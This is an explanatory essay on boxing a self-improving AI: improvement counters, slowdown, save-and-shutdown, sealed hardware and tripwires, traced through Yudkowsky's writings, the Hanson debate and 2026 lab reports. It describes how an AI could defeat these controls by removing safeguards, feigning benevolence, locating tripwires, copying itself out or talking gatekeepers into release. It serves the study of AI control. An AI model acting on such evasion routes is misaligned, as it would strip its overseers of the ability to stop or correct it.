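# Boxing a self-improving AI: slowing it, shutting it down and keeping it sealed

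## The proposal, its origin and its terms

AI boxing is the practice of running an artificial intelligence on isolated hardware with only a few narrow, monitored channels to the outside. Aaron Gertler's *AI boxing*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies it as a method of capability control in which the makers design the system's environment to minimize its contact with the outside world.

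Many boxing proposals begin with the system already in the box. A less familiar version adds the box later. It starts with a self-improving system, or seed AI, which can change its own design to become more capable, including at making further changes. The makers watch the system as it grows. If it starts to improve too fast, they stop it partway and only then seal it in. The plan has seven steps.

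1. The makers watch how fast the system is changing itself. An improvements counter, a program that tallies those changes and triggers a response above a set number, can do part of the watching.
2. When the alarm goes off, they slow the system. It keeps running but stops improving itself, and they try to catch up.
3. If slowing fails, they shut the system down. This is an external shutdown: people or a separate mechanism impose it, and it does not depend on the system's agreement.
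4. They store the system's complete state before the halt. Storing and halting together make a save-and-shutdown, and without the stored copy the later steps would have nothing to work on.
5. They move the copy to sealed hardware, an isolated machine with no intended way out except the channel they have built.
6. They question the system there, or examine it without running it. A person who can talk to a boxed system and has the power to release it is a gatekeeper.
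7. They decide whether to release the system, alter it, keep it in the box or destroy it.

A takeoff is the rise of a self-improving system from below human level to far above it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to weeks rather than months or years. During the takeoff, the system becomes transhuman, meaning more capable than any human in general reasoning. If it keeps improving, it becomes a superintelligence, far ahead of humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

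The plan calls for shutting the system down after a hard takeoff has clearly begun but before the system is transhuman. Response time is the time the makers need to notice the alarm, decide, act and complete the shutdown, and it has to fit within that period. Holding time is the time from the sealing of the box until the system, or something harmful it made, gets out. It has to be longer than the makers need for whatever they want to do with the system in the box.

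Self-improvement also needs a narrower definition, since nearly every learning program improves itself in some sense. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. In weak self-improvement, a process of fixed power works on a growing store of material. Human culture improves this way, because knowledge accumulates and makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brain that does the learning stays the same. In strong self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements also gets better. The plan is meant for AI that improves itself in this strong sense. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that strong self-improvement would follow an exponential curve, because it might be slower than that early on and faster later.

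### Why stop in the middle

Never letting the system improve itself would be the better policy if caution were the only aim, but it would leave researchers with little to study. A weak system with bad goals may behave much like a weak system with good ones, because neither can do very much, and a method that seems to control the system may succeed because the system is weak. Researchers would have plenty to study after a takeoff, but they might have no way to stop the system.

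*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human thought), argues that a substantial period in which such systems exist and can be used is more likely than a jump straight to runaway growth, because runaway growth requires an AI to have the ability to rewrite its own code and access to time, data and hardware, all at once. The essay also gives a more worrying reason for interest in this period, which is that people may learn how to build an AI capable of explosive self-improvement before they learn how to make one safe, and would then need some way to get through the time in between.

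Yudkowsky (1998) had earlier given a reason to doubt that the middle would last. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, he argued that each gain in intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain further gains or doesn't. He therefore expected progress to come in sharp snaps separated by bottlenecks, with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power. He based this prediction on a design he had imagined, without measurements. He also allowed that a snap might be slow enough for people to watch. The plan depends on that possibility, because it can work in a fast takeoff only if the dangerous part takes longer than the response time.

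### Eurisko and the atmosphere

The first half of the plan goes back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute released in June 2001. It is a book-length design for an AI whose goals would be benevolent and stay so while it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky calls such an AI "Friendly", with a capital F. Section 5.8, "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", covers a takeoff that arrives before anyone is ready. "Singularity" here means the arrival of transhuman intelligence and the unpredictable change that follows.

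Yudkowsky's example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat from the early 1980s. It ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could create and revise them. Yudkowsky holds that Lenat took a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched it on. He concedes that this now looks absurd. But nothing like Eurisko had existed before, and nobody yet knew that this style of AI was a dead end. The program also had no feature that could have guided a takeoff, so the only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible.

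It is hard to tell how far Eurisko could have gone. The LessWrong forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) says that the program had reportedly become world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits, but that Lenat had not released the source code and the poster knew of nobody who had confirmed the results. After half an hour with Lenat's more detailed papers, the poster still could not tell what the program's main loop looked like. In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky claimed that Eurisko had not gone far enough to be dangerous, but that it was a first step down a road of improvised self-modification that ends in disaster if people follow it far enough.

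In section 5.8 Yudkowsky compares Eurisko with a worry from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The worry was that the Trinity test of July 1945 might ignite the atmosphere, and the story he repeats puts the odds at three in a million. The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller eventually did the calculation and showed that a self-sustaining reaction in the air was impossible. Their paper is dated 1946, so it cannot be the check that cleared the test. The date does not affect Yudkowsky's point, which is that a three-in-a-million risk was worth a paper when the planet was at stake, whereas nobody, as far as he knew, had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk at all.

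The comparison is weaker as a guide to method, because the physicists could compute an answer from theory. Yudkowsky likens the level of intelligence at which self-improvement sustains itself to the critical mass of a fission bomb, but he has no equation for it. In practice, Eurisko proved safe when Lenat ran it and nothing happened.

### What the 2001 text proposes

Yudkowsky's first answer to an early takeoff is to ask an AI that could begin a hard takeoff to hold off while its programmers catch up. He calls this temporary delay a controlled ascent. He thinks it is necessary because the moment at which a takeoff becomes possible depends on the available computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much the programmers have taught it about being Friendly. A system may therefore be capable of a takeoff long before its goals are ready for one.

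The delay must be temporary, since he doubts that any sound set of goals could justify a permanent one, or a series of short ones that amounts to lost nerve. The request also works only up to what he calls the Bayesian Boundary, the point at which the AI understands its programmers well enough to anticipate everything they could tell it, so their actual words add almost no information. He expects to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout the delay. He also worries about the public, so he says a project in the middle of a takeoff should call the adviser on Friendliness whom the institute hoped to hire, and tell nobody else, himself included.

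A primitive system cannot weigh a request, so for that case he proposes writing controlled ascent as ordinary code. A counter of improvements triggers a slowdown and, if that fails, a save-and-shutdown. Going straight to the shutdown is easy to program, but he finds it "verging on the adversarial", and it leaves the programmers with a great deal to do, without the AI's help, before they can safely restart it. He would much rather the AI kept running and waited. He considers a counter tied to a save-and-shutdown only a quarter of a controlled ascent system, even with the right kind of goal behind it. He calls the coded version a "makeshift safeguard" but recommends it for every recursively self-improving program because it takes little effort and no new research.

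The code becomes less dependable as the AI matures. A young system might mistake the feature for a bug and remove it. A more reflective one might notice that it had lost eight hours and that its self-improvement was off, and treat both as faults. Yudkowsky argues that past a certain point the safeguard has to rest on reasons the AI can represent and accept, mainly that it is fallible and that too much growth without outside guidance could spoil its goals. For systems in between, he would use both, relying first on the AI's own goal of stopping and keeping the coded shutdown as a backup.

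In the hopeful version of Yudkowsky's story, the programmers arrive the next morning, insert an explanation of why the AI needs to improve itself more slowly, and restart it. Section 5.8 does not describe boxing the AI, moving it to sealed hardware or interrogating it. Yudkowsky did not trust isolation to contain the systems he feared most. He wrote that an unFriendly transhuman AI probably means a total loss for humanity even if it sits in a basement with no internet access and only a VT100, a text terminal of the late 1970s.

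### Where the box came from

The sealed hardware belongs to a separate argument on two mailing lists, SL4, which was about superhuman AI, and the older Extropians list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology. In October 2000, eight months before *Creating Friendly AI*, James Rogers suggested on the Extropians list that makers put hard limits on an AI's resources until their safeguards were in place. He thought an AI under such limits would still be extraordinarily useful. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, quoted the suggestion and replied that an AI markedly smarter than its keepers would probably talk them into releasing it eventually. If they cut off all communication to prevent this, they would own "a giant space heater". A useful box therefore needs a communication channel with a person at the other end.

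Rogers's proposal relied on his expectation that AI would rise fairly slowly. J. R. Molloy (2000), replying in the same thread, objected that the arms race Rogers foresaw would create a motive for speed and could bring superintelligence overnight. By 2004 competition had become the main argument against holding back. In *Re: AI timeframes*, J. Andrew Rogers (2004) told SL4 that a project that restrains its AI merely waits for a rival to overtake it, while a project that grows its AI as fast as possible soon can no longer control it. He is probably the same Rogers, since a correspondent calls him James. His argument is stronger against years of restraint than against a week's halt, but the later steps of the plan set no limit on how long the study may take.

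The idea of external shutdown also appeared on these lists separately from the plan. In *Re: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* (2002), an Extropians contributor called for separate shutdown circuitry and strict containment of dangerous research. The circuitry was meant to protect computer networks at large from an AI seeking resources, so it is related to the plan's external shutdown but is not the same device. Jaan Tallinn described a closer match in a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). He wanted more work on "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that stay hidden from an AI and shut it down if its behaviour departs from expected norms.

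The clearest early statement of the remaining steps comes from an opponent. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents a dialogue that Yudkowsky expected his readers to recognise. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a transhuman AI would persuade them to open the box, and offers to prove it by playing the AI in a chat.

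The next day Yudkowsky mentioned a variant closer to the plan's order of events. Colin Hales had objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but noted that some people would have the makers train the AI with exposure to the outside and box it afterwards. Late boxing also involves this earlier exposure, which gives the makers a system worth questioning but means that it already knows a good deal about people when it goes into the box.

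Nobody on either list seems to have written the seven steps down together. Watching, slowing and the save-and-shutdown come from *Creating Friendly AI*. The sealed machine, the channel and the conditional release come from a position that Yudkowsky set out in order to attack it. The two halves fit together better than their origins suggest, because the sceptic in his dialogue concedes at the start that a box might work for an AI that is dumber than human. Shutting the system down before the transhuman stage is meant to get it into the box while something like that concession still applies. The concession may not apply in full, because a system can be well past dumber-than-human and still short of transhuman. Neither speaker discusses that range, and a shutdown that waits until a hard takeoff has clearly begun could easily catch the system there.

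## Before building a box: what the plan assumes about takeoff

Whether anyone can stop a takeoff halfway depends on what kind of takeoff it is. The plan needs four things to be true:

- The takeoff happens in one system, and one team can switch that system off.
- The system's capability depends on hardware, and people can limit the hardware.
- By the time the team acts, the system has not copied itself elsewhere or set anything lasting in motion outside.
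- No rival project overtakes the team while its system stands idle.

The plan's shutdown comes from a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, who expected a takeoff in a single system. But he advised designers to assume that nobody would be able to shut it down.

### Two kinds of caution

The advice comes early in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky observes that caution means different things in forecasting and in engineering. In his example, a cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky applies this contrast to AI in a table, summarized below.

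| Subject | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or real-world trials | Fast and self-directed, with no human input on the way |
| Where a takeoff can start | Near human-level intelligence | In a self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| Length of the takeoff | Months or years to transhuman | Hours or weeks to superintelligence |
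| What the AI's good goals must survive | Small changes in its intelligence and design | Drastic changes in both |
| The AI's position | It needs people's cooperation to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must reach transhumanity without one unrecoverable error |

Pulling the plug is in the forecaster's column, so a designer who follows Yudkowsky should not count on it. His reason is the size of the stakes. An AI that controls traffic puts a few million drivers and pedestrians at risk, while a transhuman AI puts billions of people and the whole future at risk. He calculates that a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as certainty of the first. He doesn't fully trust such arithmetic, but he accepts the general point that designers should prepare for the case that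 matters most. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely kind, so the designer's column was close to his own forecast.

Designers who took this rule to the limit could build nothing, and Yudkowsky concedes that sufficiently conservative assumptions make any problem impossible. He worries about a takeoff that starts in a system too stupid for any amount of training to have a lasting effect on it, and his footnote there refers the reader to controlled ascent. The slowdown and the shutdown are meant for this case, which careful goal design may be unable to handle.

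That seems the right place for them. An engineer who isn't allowed to rely on the plug can still install one. The table then sets demanding requirements for it. The shutdown should work within hours, on a system that may not yet have general intelligence, and without waiting for a person's approval.

The assumptions in a second table make the plan harder to carry out. Yudkowsky advises designers to assume that the software is buggy, that the hardware is untrusted and spread across the internet, that people cannot read the AIs' thinking, and that there are many AIs with different goals, each able to do severe damage on its own. If the hardware is scattered, there may be no single machine to switch off. If there are millions of AIs, stopping one leaves the others running.

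### What sets the threshold

Limiting an AI's hardware makes sense only if hardware helps determine when a takeoff becomes possible. It does if Yudkowsky is right that the threshold for takeoff depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on how safe its goals are. A careless team could then cross that threshold just by buying a bigger computer.

He concludes that if the first working AI is inefficient, its makers will need a great deal of computing power to get it running, so it will have much further to rise once it learns to use that power well. Delay also makes things worse in one respect, because computers keep improving. The later AI arrives, the lower the level of intelligence at which a takeoff can begin, and the faster it will go.

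If computing power helps set the threshold for takeoff, withholding it should delay takeoff, as James Rogers suggested in 2000. But better code can make up for missing hardware, so an inefficient system on a machine with capped computing power may still be able to improve a lot without new chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, breaks recent AI progress into parts. The computing power used in the biggest training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, added another factor of about three, by Anthropic's informal estimate.

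A freeze on hardware removes only the first of these. The other two multiply to about nine, so capability could still grow as if computing power were rising ninefold a year. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers test new algorithms by running them, and a freeze would limit how many tests they could run. Even so, a hardware limit seems more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

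### One project or a whole economy

The assumption of a single system has been debated at length. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote mostly in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. They disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else or whether the gains would spread through the economy as they came.

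Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools improve one another all the time, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

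The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite this very strong head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools never made the team radically more productive, even at building tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

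He also said a leader's advantage widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help bring later ones, and narrows when firms need each other's products, follow common standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought farming and industry had spread less unequally than earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

Yudkowsky replied that in all these examples, whatever is doing the improving hardly changes. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes very rarely improve natural selection (the invention of sex is one of his exceptions). People invent science and writing, but they do it with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would have no such fixed part, and each gain could make the next one easier to find. A weak AI would make no progress this way, just as a chimpanzee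 could not redesign its own brain. But he expected that past some level of ability, progress would look nothing like the economic record.

He also expected one AI's improvements to stay with that AI, because they would be hard to transfer to an AI of a different design and people could not adopt them. He pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 shared very little of what they had learned.

Hanson thought the historical evidence for this theory was poor. He estimated that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry raised growth rates by similar amounts. Yudkowsky's account seemed to him to predict that the first increase would be much larger than the others, and to overstate the role of writing and scientific thinking in the later two. He added that an AI able to change its own design might not know how to improve it. He preferred theories that many researchers had tested against data,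 and complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to trust new ones.

Yudkowsky answered that the data fit more than one theory. Computer chips have improved at a steady pace while the people designing them thought at a constant speed, so the record cannot show what would happen if the designers ran on the latest chips. Hanson cited his own growth model, in which computers do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds that think faster than people, which was the case in dispute.

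Hanson's history is good evidence about tools that people improve, but weaker evidence about an AI that can improve itself without help. Yudkowsky admitted that he had mostly analogies for that kind of AI.

Both answers cause trouble for the plan. If Yudkowsky is right, there is one system and one team that can switch it off, as the plan requires. But the process that keeps the gains in one place also makes them come quickly, and he warned that people could not count on having time to react. If Hanson is right, people may have much more time, but improvement goes on in many firms at once and no single team can switch it off. A switch is also less necessary then, because no single AI gets far ahead of the others. The plan best fits a takeoff somewhere between the two, which neither debater argued for, local enough for one team to halt and slow enough for that team to notice.

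### How AI improves AI in 2026

So far, AI's contribution to its own progress looks more like Hanson's picture, though only a few firms lead the field. The work involves thousands of people, many models and large data centres, and accounts differ on how much AI has sped it up.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. According to figures from the report given in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

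The same article reports an interview published on November 29 in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities. The article uses the phrase to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next systems. This is compatible with the October finding, because a lab can depend heavily on such help while its overall pace hardly changes, for instance if the remaining human steps limit the pace. Strong self-improvement, as Yudkowsky defined it in 2002, requires much more, namely that the improving process itself gets better. The report behind the October finding is also better evidence about speed, since it was meant to assess acceleration, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success.

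Anthropic appears to have sped up more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of Anthropic's pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

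According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. A company has little reason to hide insights that its rivals couldn't use. Improvements evidently transfer between today's labs, which fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, and the leaders try to stop them from leaking.

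When AI works alone, the results are much weaker. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent frontier models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains. This early result rests on a comparison with one technique, but it concerns the ability that matters most here, improving AI without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

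For now, a lab could slow its AI's improvement a good deal by sending its engineers home, which is a crude form of controlled ascent that needs no counter. The plan is for the time when that would no longer work.

There may be no single system to stop. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. Such a group could improve even if no member could improve itself. The makers would have to halt all the agents and store their states, along with the messages and shared files that connect them. That might be feasible inside one company's data centres, but it is much harder if the agents belong to different companies.

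### Copies and rivals

The plan assumes one AI on one machine, with a risk that it might copy itself. Today developers run many copies of an AI themselves, because that is how they sell it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AIs running at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 coming from more hardware and a factor of ten from running each AI more efficiently. Copies on the developer's own servers complicate the plan, since the off switch has to reach all of them, but the developer still controls them.

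Halting the original AI would not stop a copy on someone else's computer. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. The plan is to act before the system is transhuman, but ordinary human intruders can break into a computer and copy files to it. A system could plausibly learn to do the same before it surpassed people at everything else.

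The AI could also start something that continues after it is shut down. Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could develop nanotechnology by ordering DNA from one commercial laboratory and having another turn it into protein. This would take as long as the laboratories took to fill the orders. Whether or not that route would work, shutting down the AI would not cancel orders it had already placed. A team would therefore need to limit and record the system's outside contacts before the alarm, which is a large part of what a box does. If the team boxes the system later, it has to assume that more of the system's earlier contacts were harmless.

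A lab six months ahead of an equally fast competitor can halt for a week and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it spent a year studying the system in a box. J. Andrew Rogers raised this objection to restraint in 2004. If Yudkowsky is right about recursion, the danger is greater, because the competitor may begin its own takeoff during the halt. If Hanson is right, the lab loses mostly money and position by halting, but the halt does little to delay AI worldwide.

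A takeoff would be easier to halt if labs agreed to stop together, or if the most advanced AI were in fewer hands. But a single team that could reliably stop the takeoff would also hold enormous power over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and making the best AI available to many parties, so that nobody can seize extreme power. Halting a takeoff would then require many competing parties to shut down their systems.

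### Safeguards against a system's will

Yudkowsky objects to this kind of engineering even where the four assumptions hold. He criticises the "adversarial attitude", in which developers treat the AI as an opponent to keep under control. He wants the AI and its makers to have the same aims, which he calls unity of will. A maturing AI may mistake an unexplained safeguard for a fault and remove it, so a shutdown imposed from outside gets weaker as the system gets more dangerous.

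In a footnote, he does allow programmers to install a hidden shutdown if a wiser version of the AI would later agree that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need it. If the programmers are wrong about that, the AI must at least believe that they made an honest mistake. This test is fairly generous. An AI with decent goals could easily see why people who couldn't check those goals had wanted a way to stop it, and it might also see why they had wanted a box.

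Yudkowsky himself says that if an AI with humanlike understanding had the wrong goals, it would probably realise that it and the programmers were automatically at odds, and would pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He allows that it might instead offer a bargain, to stay stored on disk until it can receive citizens' rights, but he doesn't treat this as the case to plan for. A cooperative safeguard protects people only from the mistakes of an AI that shares their aims. If the AI has stopped sharing them, people need a safeguard that works without its consent.

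No such device is reliable by itself, but several together may be. Yudkowsky makes this argument elsewhere in the book, where he considers breeding AIs and screening out harmful mutations. He proposes one screen that should catch every harmful mutation and a second, far more thorough one behind it. Perhaps a thousand harmful mutations would pass the first screen and fail the second before one passed both. The first one caught by the second screen would therefore be a warning, and he says the breeders should then abandon the method as unsafe. Similarly, if the plan's slowdown fails but its shutdown works, the makers have lost one layer of protection and learned that their AI can defeat it.

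How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. If the slowdown, the shutdown and the box each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if half of each layer's failures have a single shared cause, such as a system that has worked out how all three operate, all three fail together about one time in twenty, which is only half the failure rate of a single layer.

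A capable AI might look for a way past the screens, which mutations don't do. So the argument for layers is strongest for the weaker systems the plan hopes to catch, and it loses force as a system learns more about its surroundings. The argument also favours layers that differ in kind, because a goal inside the AI and a second goal written by the same programmers may share the same mistake, while a power switch on the wall is unlikely to share it.

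## Setting the alarm: how to tell that a takeoff has begun

The makers have to recognise a hard takeoff while they can still act, but it is not obvious when one has begun. They need something to measure and a value at which they will stop the system. Yudkowsky's 2001 improvements counter is a crude way to provide both.

### Fifty days' work in one day

Yudkowsky explains the counter with an imaginary program that resembles Eurisko. The count goes up by one each time the program creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. The program makes about 1,000 improvements on an ordinary day. The alarm goes off at 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, and there are also lower and higher thresholds.

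| Improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None, since this is a normal day's work |
| 10,000 | A short notice to the programmers |
| 50,000 | The system stops improving itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | Save-and-shutdown |
| 51,050 | A coded emergency shutdown, for an AI that was supposed to stop itself at 51,000 and didn't |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 leaves room for learning that continues automatically after the system stops trying to improve. Yudkowsky doesn't derive any of these figures. He accepts fifty days' worth of change because a primitive system would probably still be some way from rewriting all its source code, including the counter.

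He wanted the program to check the count after every improvement, not once an hour. If the program suddenly began to make 1,000 improvements a second, checking after each one would set off the alarm at the 50,000th. With an hourly check, up to 3.6 million could go by first. The more frequent check adds almost no work, because the computer only has to compare two numbers.

Yudkowsky admits that the counter would miss a takeoff in two cases. It counts all improvements equally, so it would miss a takeoff in which their number stayed normal while their quality rose sharply. It would also miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He thought the counter gave 90% of the possible functionality for 10% of the effort, but nobody has seen a takeoff, so the 90% can only be a figure of speech.

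The blind spot for quality seems more serious. Strong self-improvement also improves the process that produces changes, and a better process might well make fewer and larger ones. A program that replaced a thousand small adjustments with one good redesign would lower its count of changes just as the takeoff began.

### Counting what nobody has checked

The 24-hour counter also doesn't detect slow accumulation. A system that made 49,000 improvements every day would never set off the alarm, and after a month it would have made nearly 1.5 million.

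Yudkowsky suggests a more general version that counts only the improvements no programmer has validated. A programmer presses a button to validate every improvement made up to, say, half an hour earlier. If someone does this at the end of each working day, the count stays near 1,000 and the alarm doesn't go off. If the system speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour while the programmers are watching, they can let it run by pressing the button every few hours.

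Suppose the whole team goes on holiday for two weeks. At the normal rate, the system makes 14,000 improvements in that time, so the programmers get the first notice on the tenth day but no alarm. If it averages more than about 3,570 a day, the count passes 50,000 before they return, and the system stops improving until they have looked at it. That limit is about three and a half times the normal pace, compared with almost fifty times when the team validates every evening. The limit should get tighter the longer nobody looks, and it does.

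The button is the weak point, because pressing it shows only that somebody looked, not how much they understood. At 10,000 improvements an hour, the system makes nearly three a second, too fast for anyone to review. The programmers would have to judge by the system's general behaviour. Yudkowsky himself says the button means that the AI "still looked OK as of half an hour ago", but an AI hiding bad goals would take care to look OK.

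### False alarms and missed ones

Many bursts of improvement run out. Yudkowsky expected this, and wrote that any given alarm would almost certainly not mean a takeoff had begun. He didn't much mind false alarms, because a program that improves quickly for a short time may change beyond recognition overnight, and its programmers would want to be there to watch even if it never became dangerous.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose harmless bursts set off the alarm once in 1,000 days, and a real takeoff, which always sets it off, begins once in 100,000 days. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Halting the AI at every alarm is still worthwhile if an unstopped takeoff would do more than a hundred times as much harm as a needless halt, and if halting would prevent that harm.

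An uncontrolled takeoff could be catastrophic, which is a reason to set the alarm's threshold low. But needless halts also do harm, and how much depends on what is halted. Leaving a research program idle overnight does its owners little harm, whereas a company that has to stop its main line of work loses money and falls behind its rivals. People also get used to alarms. After ninety-nine false ones, a programmer will probably glance at the hundredth and let the program continue.

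The plan is to shut the system down only once a hard takeoff has *clearly* begun, but the system keeps improving while its makers gather enough evidence to be sure. Yudkowsky's graded thresholds are a sensible way around this problem. A count of 50,000 is weak evidence of a takeoff, so it triggers only a pause in self-improvement. If the count still reaches 51,000 after the pause should have taken effect, that is much better evidence that something is wrong, and the makers shut the system down.

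### Tripwires

The counter is a tripwire, a preset sign of failure that triggers a stop. Other tripwires, such as the hidden mechanisms that Jaan Tallinn wanted in 2011, would respond to what a system does rather than how fast it changes.

Yudkowsky returned to tripwires years after 2001, in a discussion on LessWrong. Another participant had called boxing one of several layers of security, in which a wrong action by the AI would signal that its goals had gone wrong. Yudkowsky answered that this was not boxing, a word he used for a person matching wits with a possibly hostile transhuman over a text channel, which he considered stupid. To set a tripwire, designers choose an event that would make failure likely enough to justify a shutdown and have a program look for it, without anyone conversing with the AI. His example was an AI forming the goal of deceiving its programmers. The tripwire should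 detect the goal as it forms, before the AI starts searching for a way to achieve it.

His definition of boxing is narrower than the usual one, and the other participant pointed out that people can put tripwires inside a box. But the distinction matters for this plan because the makers need a working alarm before they have a box.

Yudkowsky didn't expect much from tripwires either. An AI that rewrites itself will keep a tripwire only if it judges that, once the tripwire is triggered, being suspended and examined is better than carrying on. He considered designing goals that produce this judgement a hard open problem. He thought a tripwire's real use was to reveal an unsafe approach early enough for people to abandon it, and that it was suicidal to fix the fault instead and declare the AI back on track.

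That is much stricter than his 2001 text, which let the programmers restart the AI the next morning. The two positions can be reconciled because a burst of improvement, unlike an attempt to deceive, is usually innocent. The makers should decide beforehand which alarms permit a restart. They could reasonably proceed with the rest of the plan after a speed alarm, but after a deception alarm they would already have good reason to think the system hostile, so they should give its answers much less weight when they question it.

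A third participant objected that a transhuman AI could work out where the tripwires were by modelling the people who had placed them. The objection is weaker for a system that is not yet transhuman, but it still applies, because current models have been trained on a great deal of what people have written about AI safety, including tripwires.

### A threshold for a whole company

Nobody could run the original 2001 counter on a modern AI. Developers improve a large language model mainly by training it, and each training step changes billions of numbers slightly, so we would learn almost nothing from counting the changes. The self-improving system is also more a company, with its researchers, models and data centres, than a program.

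The version that counts unvalidated changes applies best to today's labs. A lab could count the changes to its code and training methods that AI made and no person reviewed. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of code changes needed no repeated human guidance or contribution, according to figures for October 2026. A sudden rise in that share would be the kind of warning Yudkowsky had in mind, though it too would not measure the quality of the changes.

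Anthropic measures results instead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to reach it. The first is a model that can do the work of the company's entire research staff, including engineers, at a competitive price. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

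In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It would not count if researchers wrote twice as much code but their models improved hardly any faster.

This measure fills the gap that Yudkowsky admitted, because it reflects how good the improvements are as well as how many there are. It is also far more sensitive to a lasting change, since its threshold is twice the normal pace and his was fifty times. But it is slower, because a year's progress takes much of a year to measure, while a program can count improvements as they happen.

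In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. On November 9 it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the announcement, which concerned the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

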